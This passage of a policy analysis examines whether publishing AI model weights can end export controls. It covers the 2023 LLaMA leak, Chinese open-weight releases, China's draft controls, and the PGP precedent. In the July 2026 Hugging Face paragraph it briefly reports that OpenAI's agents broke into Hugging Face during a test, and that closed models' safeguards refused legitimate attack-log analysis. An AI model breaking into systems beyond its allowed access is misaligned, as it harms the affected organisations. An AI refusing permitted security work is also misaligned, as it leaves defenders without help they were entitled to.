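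An open release is little evidence that the rule motivated it, because companies have many other reasons to publish. Habibi finds that large technology companies are about 20 percent more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers, other things being equal, and argues that they gain from outside improvements to software they use across many products. A fair test would compare similar developers with and without something to gain from decontrol. If both groups published equally often, and neither changed its behaviour when the rule was introduced or removed, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the rule encourages release.

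## What did the 2023 LLaMA leak change?

The March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. No export control covered model weights at the time, so the leak can't show how people behave when releasing a model would end a control. But it does show that a restricted model can become available to everyone within days, and it provides a real case for testing the rules described above.

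### From research release to public download

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta said it was "publicly releasing" them, but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a licence that banned commercial use. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted to let researchers without huge computing resources study problems such as bias and misinformation, while limiting misuse.

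On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly. A researcher with access to Meta's official files compared them with the leaked ones and told The Verge that they matched.

The leaker had accidentally left their own download link from Meta inside the torrent. Shawn Presser, a research scientist writing as shawwn in *llama-dl*, noticed that the link still worked and was much faster than the torrent, so he published a script that used it. Meta shut off the link a couple of hours later, and Presser switched the script to his own copy. The script downloaded all four models, about 235 gigabytes, in under two hours.

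Presser wanted individual hackers to be able to experiment with the same tools as professionals. He also argued that his own views hardly mattered, because "determined hackers can get it themselves anyway". He was a private individual making the argument for availability-based decontrol within days of the leak. He was right that the torrent would survive without him, but his script made the weights easier to get, which would have slightly strengthened the argument for the next person to make it.

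Meta did not deny the leak. Vice reported that the company asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove at least one copy, calling it an "unauthorized distribution" and a copyright infringement. Meta also continued its access programme. A spokesperson told Computing that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness" (*Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*).

### Tools and derivatives

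At first, hardware seemed likely to limit the leak's effects. The AI researcher Stella Biderman told Computing that most people did not own a machine that could run the largest LLaMA model.

Programmers soon eased this limit for the smaller models. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary computer by storing each weight in about a quarter of the usual space, with some loss of accuracy. This shrank the smallest model from about 14 gigabytes to about 4. On 11 March 2023, Simon Willison's *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* described LLaMA as proof that language models could run on consumer hardware. The next day, another programmer got it running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, with 4 gigabytes of memory.

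Other groups trained LLaMA further. In mid-March, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. They put the cost at less than $600. Later that month, university researchers released Vicuna, which they had made by training the 13-billion-weight model on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. This cost about $300. Neither figure includes Meta's spending on training LLaMA, which was by far the most expensive step.

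These groups took some account of Meta's licence. When Stanford announced Alpaca, it held back the weights and said it had asked Meta for guidance on releasing them. Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users needed a copy of LLaMA to reconstruct the model. In April, Justine (2023), a contributor to llama.cpp, was still telling new users to request the weights from Meta.

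University researchers could get LLaMA by applying, so Alpaca and Vicuna might well have existed without the leak. The leak mattered more for hobbyists and companies, who could now run LLaMA and its derivatives without Meta's approval.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on technology and law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They said the leak had significantly increased the sophistication of the AI models available to the public (U.S. Senate, 2023). They wrote that the weights had spread "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta should have known this would happen, given how few protections it had used.

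The senators worried mainly about fraud, spam, malware and harassment. They wrote, for example, that ChatGPT refused a request for a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money", but LLaMA produced it. They acknowledged that open models keep a few large companies from dominating AI and help outside researchers find flaws.

In their letter to Meta, the senators asked how many researchers the company had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers instead of giving them copies. They did not propose an export control or ask Meta to stop releasing models. Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source* still saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

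Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially.

### Was anyone trying to escape a control?

Little is known about the leaker's motives, and Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. The best clue is a proposal on LLaMA's GitHub page to add the torrent link to "save bandwidth". Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* interpreted this as mockery of Meta's application process. If a restriction provoked the leak, it was probably Meta's own, but the person who made the proposal may not have been the leaker.

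Leaving a personal download link in the torrent also looks more like carelessness than strategy. Someone who planned to profit from the legal effects of a leak would presumably have hidden their identity better.

Meta may have secretly welcomed the leak, but nobody has produced evidence that it arranged it, and weak security explains what happened just as well. The senators put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduces a post from the day of the announcement in which one of LLaMA's developers described the weights as "open and available". However, Meta closed the leaked link and sent takedown requests.

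### Would the leaked weights have been "published"?

A publication exemption would have covered LLaMA only if the leaked weights were available "without restrictions" on their further dissemination. Meta's licence restricted what approved researchers could do with the weights, and Meta never gave the public permission to share them.

The current wording of the definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). While BIS was drafting it, a commenter pointed out that it did not seem to cover information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". BIS agreed but did not change the text, replying that other laws deal with such cases. Another commenter warned of "intentional abuse". BIS answered only that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR.

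Other statements by BIS suggest that the leaked weights would have counted as published:

- Copyright is not one of the restrictions that prevent something from being published. Meta relied on copyright in its takedown request, and people who used the torrent had never signed its licence.
- Researchers may export a conference paper even if releasing it breaks an agreement with their government sponsor, according to questions and answers that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued with the rule. A broken promise of secrecy therefore doesn't always keep material under control.

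There is also some evidence against this reading. In the same document, BIS says that results of government-funded research become subject to the EAR if researchers disclose them without a security review that their funding requires. That answer concerns a separate exemption for fundamental research, but it shows that BIS sometimes considers whether a disclosure was authorised. A lawyer could also argue that a licence written for a particular model restricts that model's spread more than ordinary copyright does.

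The leaked weights would probably have counted as published, because BIS knew that the definition did not mention leaks and chose not to change it. But an official who wanted to reach the opposite conclusion would have had some grounds for it.

If the weights did count, the leaker still might not have broken export law by posting them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Under the eCFR, this exclusion also covers material given to researchers doing fundamental research, but only if the sender intends it to become public, and Meta intended to keep LLaMA restricted. If weights like LLaMA's had required an export licence, Meta could have needed one to send them to an approved researcher abroad, even though an anonymous poster would not have needed one to publish them online. The poster would still have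 risked penalties under other laws.

### Which closed models would the leak have freed?

The 2025 rule would not have applied to LLaMA. Training the largest version on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND formula, roughly 180 times fewer than the rule's threshold of 10²⁶. No closed model known in early 2023 reached that threshold either.

If a similar rule had been in force with a threshold of 10²³ operations, though, and officials had counted the leak as publication, the comparison exemption would have lifted controls on some closed models. It would have covered those trained with fewer operations than were needed to match the largest LLaMA using efficient published methods. A reasonable estimate of that limit is 5.5 × 10²³, the number of operations Meta used to train the model, because Meta's methods were among the most efficient of the time.

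*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril, Izacard and colleagues, 2023) compares the LLaMA models with several closed ones. The table combines these comparisons with training totals calculated from the model sizes and training data that the closed models' developers reported. OpenAI did not disclose the size or training data of GPT-4, which it released eleven days after the leak.

| Closed model | Training operations | Compared with the largest LLaMA | After the leak |
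|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.2 × 10²³ | Weaker | No licence needed |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 5.9 × 10²³ | Similar | Licence needed |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Similar | Licence needed |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Undisclosed, probably far higher | Stronger | Licence needed |

The exemption would have done little harm here. It would have lifted controls on GPT-3, which was almost three years old and generally worse than what people could already download. It would have been too strict with PaLM, keeping it controlled because Google had used nearly five times as many operations to train it as LLaMA needed for similar results. Chinchilla is too close to the threshold for this estimate to show whether it would have been exempt.

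GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is harder to judge because OpenAI did not disclose its training total. If that total was below the bar, the leak would have lifted controls on a model that followed instructions much better than LLaMA, which Meta had trained only to continue text.

The result also depends on which versions leaked. Touvron and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and Meta had trained it with only about 8 × 10²² operations. If only the two smaller versions had leaked, the controls on GPT-3 would have stayed in place even though anyone could download a better model.

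### Did the leak make Meta more open?

The leak may well have contributed to Meta's move from a research-only licence in February to a commercial one in July. Thousands of people were building on LLaMA, and keeping commercial users out had become harder to justify once the weights were widely available. In March, Willison predicted that unless Meta relaxed its terms, LLaMA would become a proof of concept while developers moved to a fully open model. Meta therefore had a reason to loosen the licence if it wanted to keep the developers LLaMA had attracted.

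But Meta was already inclined towards openness. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases LLaMA to democratize access to large language AI models* (2023) reported that Zuckerberg said on the day of the announcement that Meta was "committed to this open model of research". Meta had also shared earlier language models with researchers. According to The New York Times (2023), it put Galactica, a model for scientific writing, online for anyone to try in November 2022, and shut it down after three days when it produced nonsense such as a paper on the history of bears in space. That embarrassment may help explain why Meta was more careful with LLaMA.

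Meta also had less to lose than its competitors, because it earned its money from advertising and did not sell access to a language model. It had begun training Llama 2 in January 2023, before the leak, although this doesn't show when it decided on a commercial licence. By June, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a commercial version, so the senators' letter evidently did not deter Meta.

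The leak probably affected the timing and terms of Meta's later releases more than the decision to make them, though internal documents from the spring of 2023 could show otherwise. Meta kept version 1.1 of Muse Spark closed in 2026, which fits a commercial explanation for the earlier releases better than the claim that the leak converted Meta to openness.

### A later leak, and LLaMA today

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the model by training Llama 2 further, so the leak exposed a private derivative of weights that were already public. As with LLaMA, there is no sign that the leaker was thinking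 about export controls.

The month after one of its own models leaked, Mistral launched its new flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model. This is another reason to doubt that leaks push developers to release their models openly when they have a product to sell.

LLaMA would no longer affect a comparison exemption, because open models overtook it long ago. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the largest LLaMA scored about 63 percent, while DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, scored about 88 percent. In February 2023, Willison (2023) found it notable that a 13-billion-weight LLaMA could run on a single graphics processor. In November 2026, he described Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion weights, interpreting other models' weights on his laptop.

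## Do Chinese open-weight releases set the limits for everyone else?

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so under a comparison exemption, Chinese releases would be the most likely to trigger the lifting of controls on American closed models. Whether they could depends on how far they trail the best closed models and how the rule measures that gap.

### The models and their users

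The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 trained to work through problems step by step before answering. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the files. R1 therefore clearly counts as "published", which was in doubt for the leaked LLaMA weights.

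Alibaba's Qwen family ranges from models small enough to run on a phone to models that need a data centre. The company publishes many of them under similarly permissive licences but has kept some of the largest closed. Developers have downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times and use them as the base for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review. Singapore's national language model and the UAE's K2 Think are both built on Qwen.

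Three more releases raised the standard in 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in the spring. In mid-June Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, and US government evaluators called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July and published the weights later.

In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that they processed 119.1 trillion tokens there in one week of November and had led the ranking for 29 weeks in a row. It also cites an official Chinese count of more than 10 billion downloads of the country's open models.

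These figures show wide use, but they don't measure market share. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, and a company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't appear in its statistics. Download counts include automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly.

An incident in July 2026 shows why a weaker open model can still be the better choice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face wanted to use an AI model to analyse the attack. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work because it involved sending them real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

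### How far behind are they?

Researchers usually express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They find the American model that a Chinese one roughly matches and count how much earlier the American one came out.

Using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, has evaluated individual Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared leading open-weight models with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 on cyber tasks.

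| Evaluator | Models assessed | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese models since 2023, open or closed | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, depending on the measure |

Part of the disagreement comes from which dates are compared. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which The National Law Review describes as about six months older. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about four months later, in mid-June. Counting to CAISI's evaluation in July instead gives a gap closer to six months.

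The gap also grows between releases. Suppose a new open model arrives four months behind the frontier and the next one comes out six months later. Just before that next release, the best open model is ten months behind, even though developers' abilities haven't declined. An evaluator who tests then can measure a gap more than twice as large as one who tests right after the first release.

Evaluators also measure the gap against different frontier models. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved institutions, and the gap would be shorter if measured against models that anyone can use. Epoch's average includes closed Chinese models as well as open ones, but closed models don't raise a baseline of published weights. The gap depends on the tasks tested too, since a developer can concentrate on coding and neglect something else.

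All of these estimates put open models behind the frontier, but not by years. If an American control had a comparison exemption based on overall performance, a gap of four to eight months would mean the control lasted roughly that long for each closed model. A company that needed a licence to export Opus 4.6 in February would no longer have needed one by the summer, because of Z.ai's open-weight release.

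### The measure decides who sets the baseline

The American rule of 2025 compared training operations, and by that measure even the best Chinese models barely register. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

V3's training compute was about thirty times below the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so officials estimating the compute needed to match V3 would have arrived at about the same number or a lower one. Every closed model below that number was already exempt, so V3's release, though it shook the American industry, could not have lifted controls on any model.

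A performance test might have given a different answer, depending on what it measured. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a closed model, in February 2025. It probably took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, though OpenAI never gave a figure. The developers reported that R1 solved about 80 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition and GPT-4.5 about 37 percent. On short factual questions, R1 was right about 30 percent of the time and GPT-4.5 about 62 percent. A rule based on mathematics would have lifted the control on GPT-4.5 as soon as the model existed, while a rule based on factual knowledge would have kept it.

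The same holds for the models of 2026. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Officials might have estimated a higher number for Kimi K3 if they had assumed less efficient methods than Moonshot's. Moonshot puts the efficiency gain over its previous generation at about 2.5 times, according to *中國企業發布全球參數最大開源模型Kimi3 K3 參數規模達2.8萬億* (吳, 2026). Even if K3 had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations and officials had ignored that entire gain, their estimate would have been only 5 × 10²⁵, half of the 10²⁶ needed to matter.

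K3 did far better on the leaderboards. Uren notes that it came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on building web pages. If a comparison exemption had used Frontend Code Arena, publishing K3 would have lifted controls on every closed model then on the list. Moonshot itself was more modest, ranking K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

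A Chinese developer therefore had no practical power to end controls under the rule the United States wrote, but would have had a good deal of power under a rule based on performance. The compute test prevented this only because it did not take into account what people could already download.

### Why do Chinese developers publish?

Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, said in an interview quoted by Uren that, for now, the company has to be open if it wants people to use its models. Foreign customers had little reason to trust an unfamiliar Chinese company with their data, and they don't have to if they can run the model on their own machines. ChinaTalk describes the strategy as giving up revenue in exchange for trust, brand recognition and worldwide adoption.

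Developers can still earn revenue from a model after publishing its weights. People's Daily points out that they can charge for cloud hosting, fine-tuning and software agents built on the model. Few customers have the hardware to run a model with trillions of weights, so many will pay someone to host it, and the developer is an obvious choice.

The timing also counts against the idea that these companies published to loosen American rules. DeepSeek released V3 before the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its control on weights in January 2025. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the control, so Chinese developers no longer had a reason to undermine it, but they kept publishing larger models. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026.

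The Chinese companies also had little to gain, since lifting American controls would mainly have helped their American competitors. They wanted chips from Washington, but no exemption in the 2025 rule offered chips in return for publishing a model.

The Chinese government might see things differently from the companies. SHINE's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the 2025 rule when it came out, including its restrictions on model parameters. Officials who hoped to make American controls look futile would have welcomed strong open models. But the ministry complained about obstacles to trade, and nobody has produced evidence that it asked a developer to publish a model to undermine the controls. Evidence of such a request, or of a subsidy tied to the date of an American rule, would change this assessment.

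### Effects on American companies and policy

R1 visibly affected what OpenAI said about openness. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, chief executive Sam Altman said in response to questions on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy was not the highest priority. He also expected OpenAI's lead to be smaller than in earlier years.

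That August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, after a study that compared their risks with those of existing open models. R1 probably hastened the release, but the pressure was competitive. No export control kept OpenAI from serving its customers at the time, so the company can't have released the models to get one lifted. It also kept its best models closed.

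In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government reacted by encouraging American companies to publish open-weight models, partly on the grounds that these could become global standards. Officials have been much warier of Chinese models. After Moonshot announced K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions "will be on the table".

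Moonshot says its gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Uren also cites two sceptics of the distillation theory, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball of OpenAI. Ball had a commercial reason to believe the theory but did not think distillation could explain K3's performance.

In these cases, Washington never lifted a control on an American model on the grounds that a Chinese one had caught up. In June 2026, the month GLM-5.2 was released, it imposed a new control on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Officials who decide case by case can decline to treat a foreign release as a reason to relax controls. Chinese releases have influenced American policy by making politicians want more American open models and fewer Chinese ones.

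### China's draft export controls

China may now restrict these releases itself. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of three tests:

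- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, meaning weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

The first figure is the same as in the defunct American rule, and no released Chinese model had reached it when the ministries published the draft. According to ChinaTalk, the second covers four models: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The second figure suits Chinese developers' designs better than a count of operations does. V3, for example, has 18 times as many weights as it uses for each token, and the 6ND formula counts only the weights used.

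But developers choose how many weights a model has, and ChinaTalk suggests that they could stay just under the limit. A more efficient design would also keep a model under the limit, even if the developer didn't intend to evade it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that in November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion weights, and claimed that it performed like models with two to three trillion. If the claim is right, the parameter test would miss GLM-5.4.

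The top-ten test would cover such a model if it ranked high enough. The draft names no official ranking, but it mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. ChinaTalk reads it as covering a model that makes the top ten on any one of these. On that reading, a cheap, popular model could need a licence just because many people abroad use it.

This last test is also a kind of comparison exemption. A model below the two fixed thresholds needs a licence only while it stays in the top ten, and better models from other companies, open or closed, can push it out. Ten strong closed releases from American laboratories could therefore loosen a Chinese control on Chinese weights, though a model would still need a licence until it had fallen out of every relevant ranking.

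### Does the draft reach open publication?

China's export controls would restrict open releases only lightly. Technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would be outside the controls. If a developer wants to open-source restricted technology, the commerce ministry promises to license it automatically as soon as the exporter files. Both points come from an official statement reproduced in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through hosted services, as they could under the American rule.

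The draft would ban the export of a smaller group of AI technologies outright. These include tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". But the public-domain exemption applies to every AI entry, as the law firm Akin explains in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). If someone leaked a banned model, its weights might therefore fall outside the controls, much as leaked weights might under American law.

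Even if approval were automatic, a Chinese developer would have to file before publishing, and the ministry could later make approval slower or conditional. Under the 2025 American rule, a developer could publish without asking anyone. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, The Straits Times, 2026).

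The comment period closed on 15 November. The draft had not taken effect by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it as a proposal. However, one part has required exporters of any listed technology to register with the commerce ministry first since the day of the announcement. Akin considers it unsettled which activities they must register.

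An account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

The public-domain exemption gives Chinese developers a reason to publish quickly. ChinaTalk observes that a company with a model above the thresholds could publish the weights before the rule is final, which would put them permanently outside the control. The benefit of doing so depends on whether companies trust that licences will be granted automatically. If they do, publishing early only spares them a filing, but if they suspect that the ministry will start refusing licences, it could keep the release from being blocked.

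Companies' actions in the following weeks are mixed evidence. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world. But Moonshot routinely publishes its models, and it had reduced this one's ability to help with cyberattacks. That looks more like an effort to satisfy the ministry than to release the model before the ministry could act. Alibaba unveiled its newest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft may have prompted that decision, but Alibaba had also kept earlier flagship versions closed when no such draft existed.

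### What would a halt change?

If Beijing stopped open publication tomorrow, the baseline would not fall, but Chinese releases would no longer raise it. With open models eight months behind the frontier and nobody else publishing, the gap would grow to 20 months after a year. New American models would then be much further ahead of anything a foreign buyer could download, so a control on them would deny that buyer more.

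If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, others would probably fill part of the gap. Nvidia, which profits when more people run models on its chips, has organised a coalition that includes Mistral, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab to build open frontier models. Meta had also announced plans to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark. A Chinese halt would strengthen the position of these American and European developers, and under a performance-based exemption, their releases would then lift controls on their competitors.

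A halt to Chinese open-weight releases would weaken one argument for decontrol, because officials could no longer say that an equivalent Chinese model was always about to appear. It would also strengthen the objection to comparison exemptions. If American law had a performance-based exemption, the Chinese commerce ministry could free closed American models from licensing by allowing the release of a strong Chinese model, or keep them under control by blocking it, and American officials would have no say in either decision.

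Chinese releases may slow even if Beijing approves every one. The November 2026 rule that repealed the American control on weights also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was late and could be delayed into 2027, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In the earlier example, where each new open model arrives four months behind the frontier, a one-year interval would widen the gap just before the next release from ten months to sixteen.

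Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly hampers intermediate updates, while the limits on computing power would hit the large training runs behind new flagships. The effect will vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other developers do, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

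## Has anyone published first in order to defeat a control?

In the best-documented case, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away an encryption program in 1991 because he feared the government would soon suppress such software. The program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), let ordinary people encrypt their email so strongly that governments could not easily read it.

That year a Senate anti-crime bill, S. 266, contained a resolution that makers of communications systems should let the government obtain the plain text of messages. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, described "a race against time" to get PGP out and wrote that he published it for free "to preempt the possibility that the Government could suppress this technology later". He gave the same account of the bill in a 1996 court declaration posted by EFF, a digital-rights group. He recalls in Brookings' *How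 Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private* that "we had to change the facts on the ground".

The resolution would not have been binding even if it had passed, and the Senate dropped it soon after PGP came out, when civil liberties groups protested. Zimmermann had published PGP to get ahead of a control that was never imposed, and by then he could not have withdrawn the program.

Zimmermann made no money from releasing PGP. He had put aside his plans for a business based on the software, and he missed five mortgage payments while writing it, according to his *PGP Marks 10 Year Anniversary* (2001). A week before the release, he learned that several large companies were backing a rival standard for encrypted email. He briefly considered not releasing PGP, but went ahead partly because he thought the rival standard's encryption was too weak.

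### How PGP spread

In June 1991, Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, an internet provider that political activists used worldwide. The other uploaded it to electronic bulletin boards and to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, where he marked the post "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann says he thought the label controlled where Usenet sent the post, but it was only advice to readers. Volunteers from around the world then helped him write PGP 2.0, which came out in September 1992 in about ten languages.

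American law at the time treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a State Department licence. The government opened a criminal investigation into Zimmermann and dropped it in early 1996.

The investigation limited what Zimmermann could say about his motives. In a 1995 letter in *Dubois' correspondence*, his lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote that Zimmermann had intended PGP for US citizens. But in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann says he wanted it to spread all over the world and could not admit this during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. His account of the Senate bill is more credible, since he kept giving it long after the risk of prosecution had passed.

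Zimmermann wanted people to have PGP before the government could stop them, and his plan did not depend on a rule that lifts controls on published items. Later he tried to use the more lenient treatment of printed material. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which readers could scan back into a computer. The State Department had already cleared another book of cryptographic source code for export, and Zimmermann expected officials to find it politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could find in a library.

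### Did PGP end the encryption controls?

The United States loosened its controls in two main steps. Before 1996, the State Department controlled encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. In late 1996, the Clinton administration transferred control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which let companies export software with keys of up to 56 bits. In return, they had to submit plans for products with "recovery" features, which let someone other than the user unlock the data.

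The second and larger step came on 14 January 2000, when the Commerce Department simplified the rules for exporting cryptography. According to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS, officials still reviewed products before sale, received reports after export, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries.

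Zimmermann credits PGP with starting the decade of conflict that led Western democracies to drop their restrictions. He is an interested party, and the timing doesn't suggest that PGP's availability was enough by itself. By 1994, PGP used a 128-bit cipher, which has 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) times as many possible keys as a 56-bit one. Anyone abroad with an internet connection could get PGP, yet in 1996 the government was still attaching conditions to the export of 56-bit products. Those conditions also promoted the kind of access to messages that S. 266 had called for in 1991.

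Foreign competition probably mattered more. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) surveyed encryption products made outside the United States and found that development was growing and spreading to more countries. Hoffman and colleagues presented the findings to Congress on 10 June 1999, and on 16 September the administration announced the policy behind the January 2000 rules. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the work as "arguably leading to changes" in the export rules. But the university is describing its own project, and the controls had begun to loosen three years before the survey.

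The survey could influence officials only through politics. The formal foreign-availability procedure excluded these encryption items, so a company could not use a list of foreign products to demand a finding under it.

The courts and Congress also put pressure on officials. In 1999, a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein* that the First Amendment protected encryption software as expression. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that in the same year the Senate Commerce Committee approved the PROTECT Act, a bill on encryption exports, but the bill went no further.

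PGP may have contributed to the foreign competition. A retired National Security Agency official told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had worried PGP's source code would teach many people to write strong encryption software. Hoffman and colleagues saw rapid growth in email encryption, but also in products that protect company networks. They linked the growth to the expansion of the internet, which would have created demand without PGP.

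PGP therefore probably helped loosen the controls by spreading expertise and drawing public attention to them, but the government might well have loosened them by 2000 anyway. Records of the administration's 1999 discussions could change this assessment if they showed that officials cited PGP as a reason for the change.

### Defense Distributed

Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, designed a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. He posted the files online in May 2013. Three days later the State Department told him to remove them, because he might have exported weapons data without permission. Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, according to *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) by Blackman, one of Wilson's lawyers.

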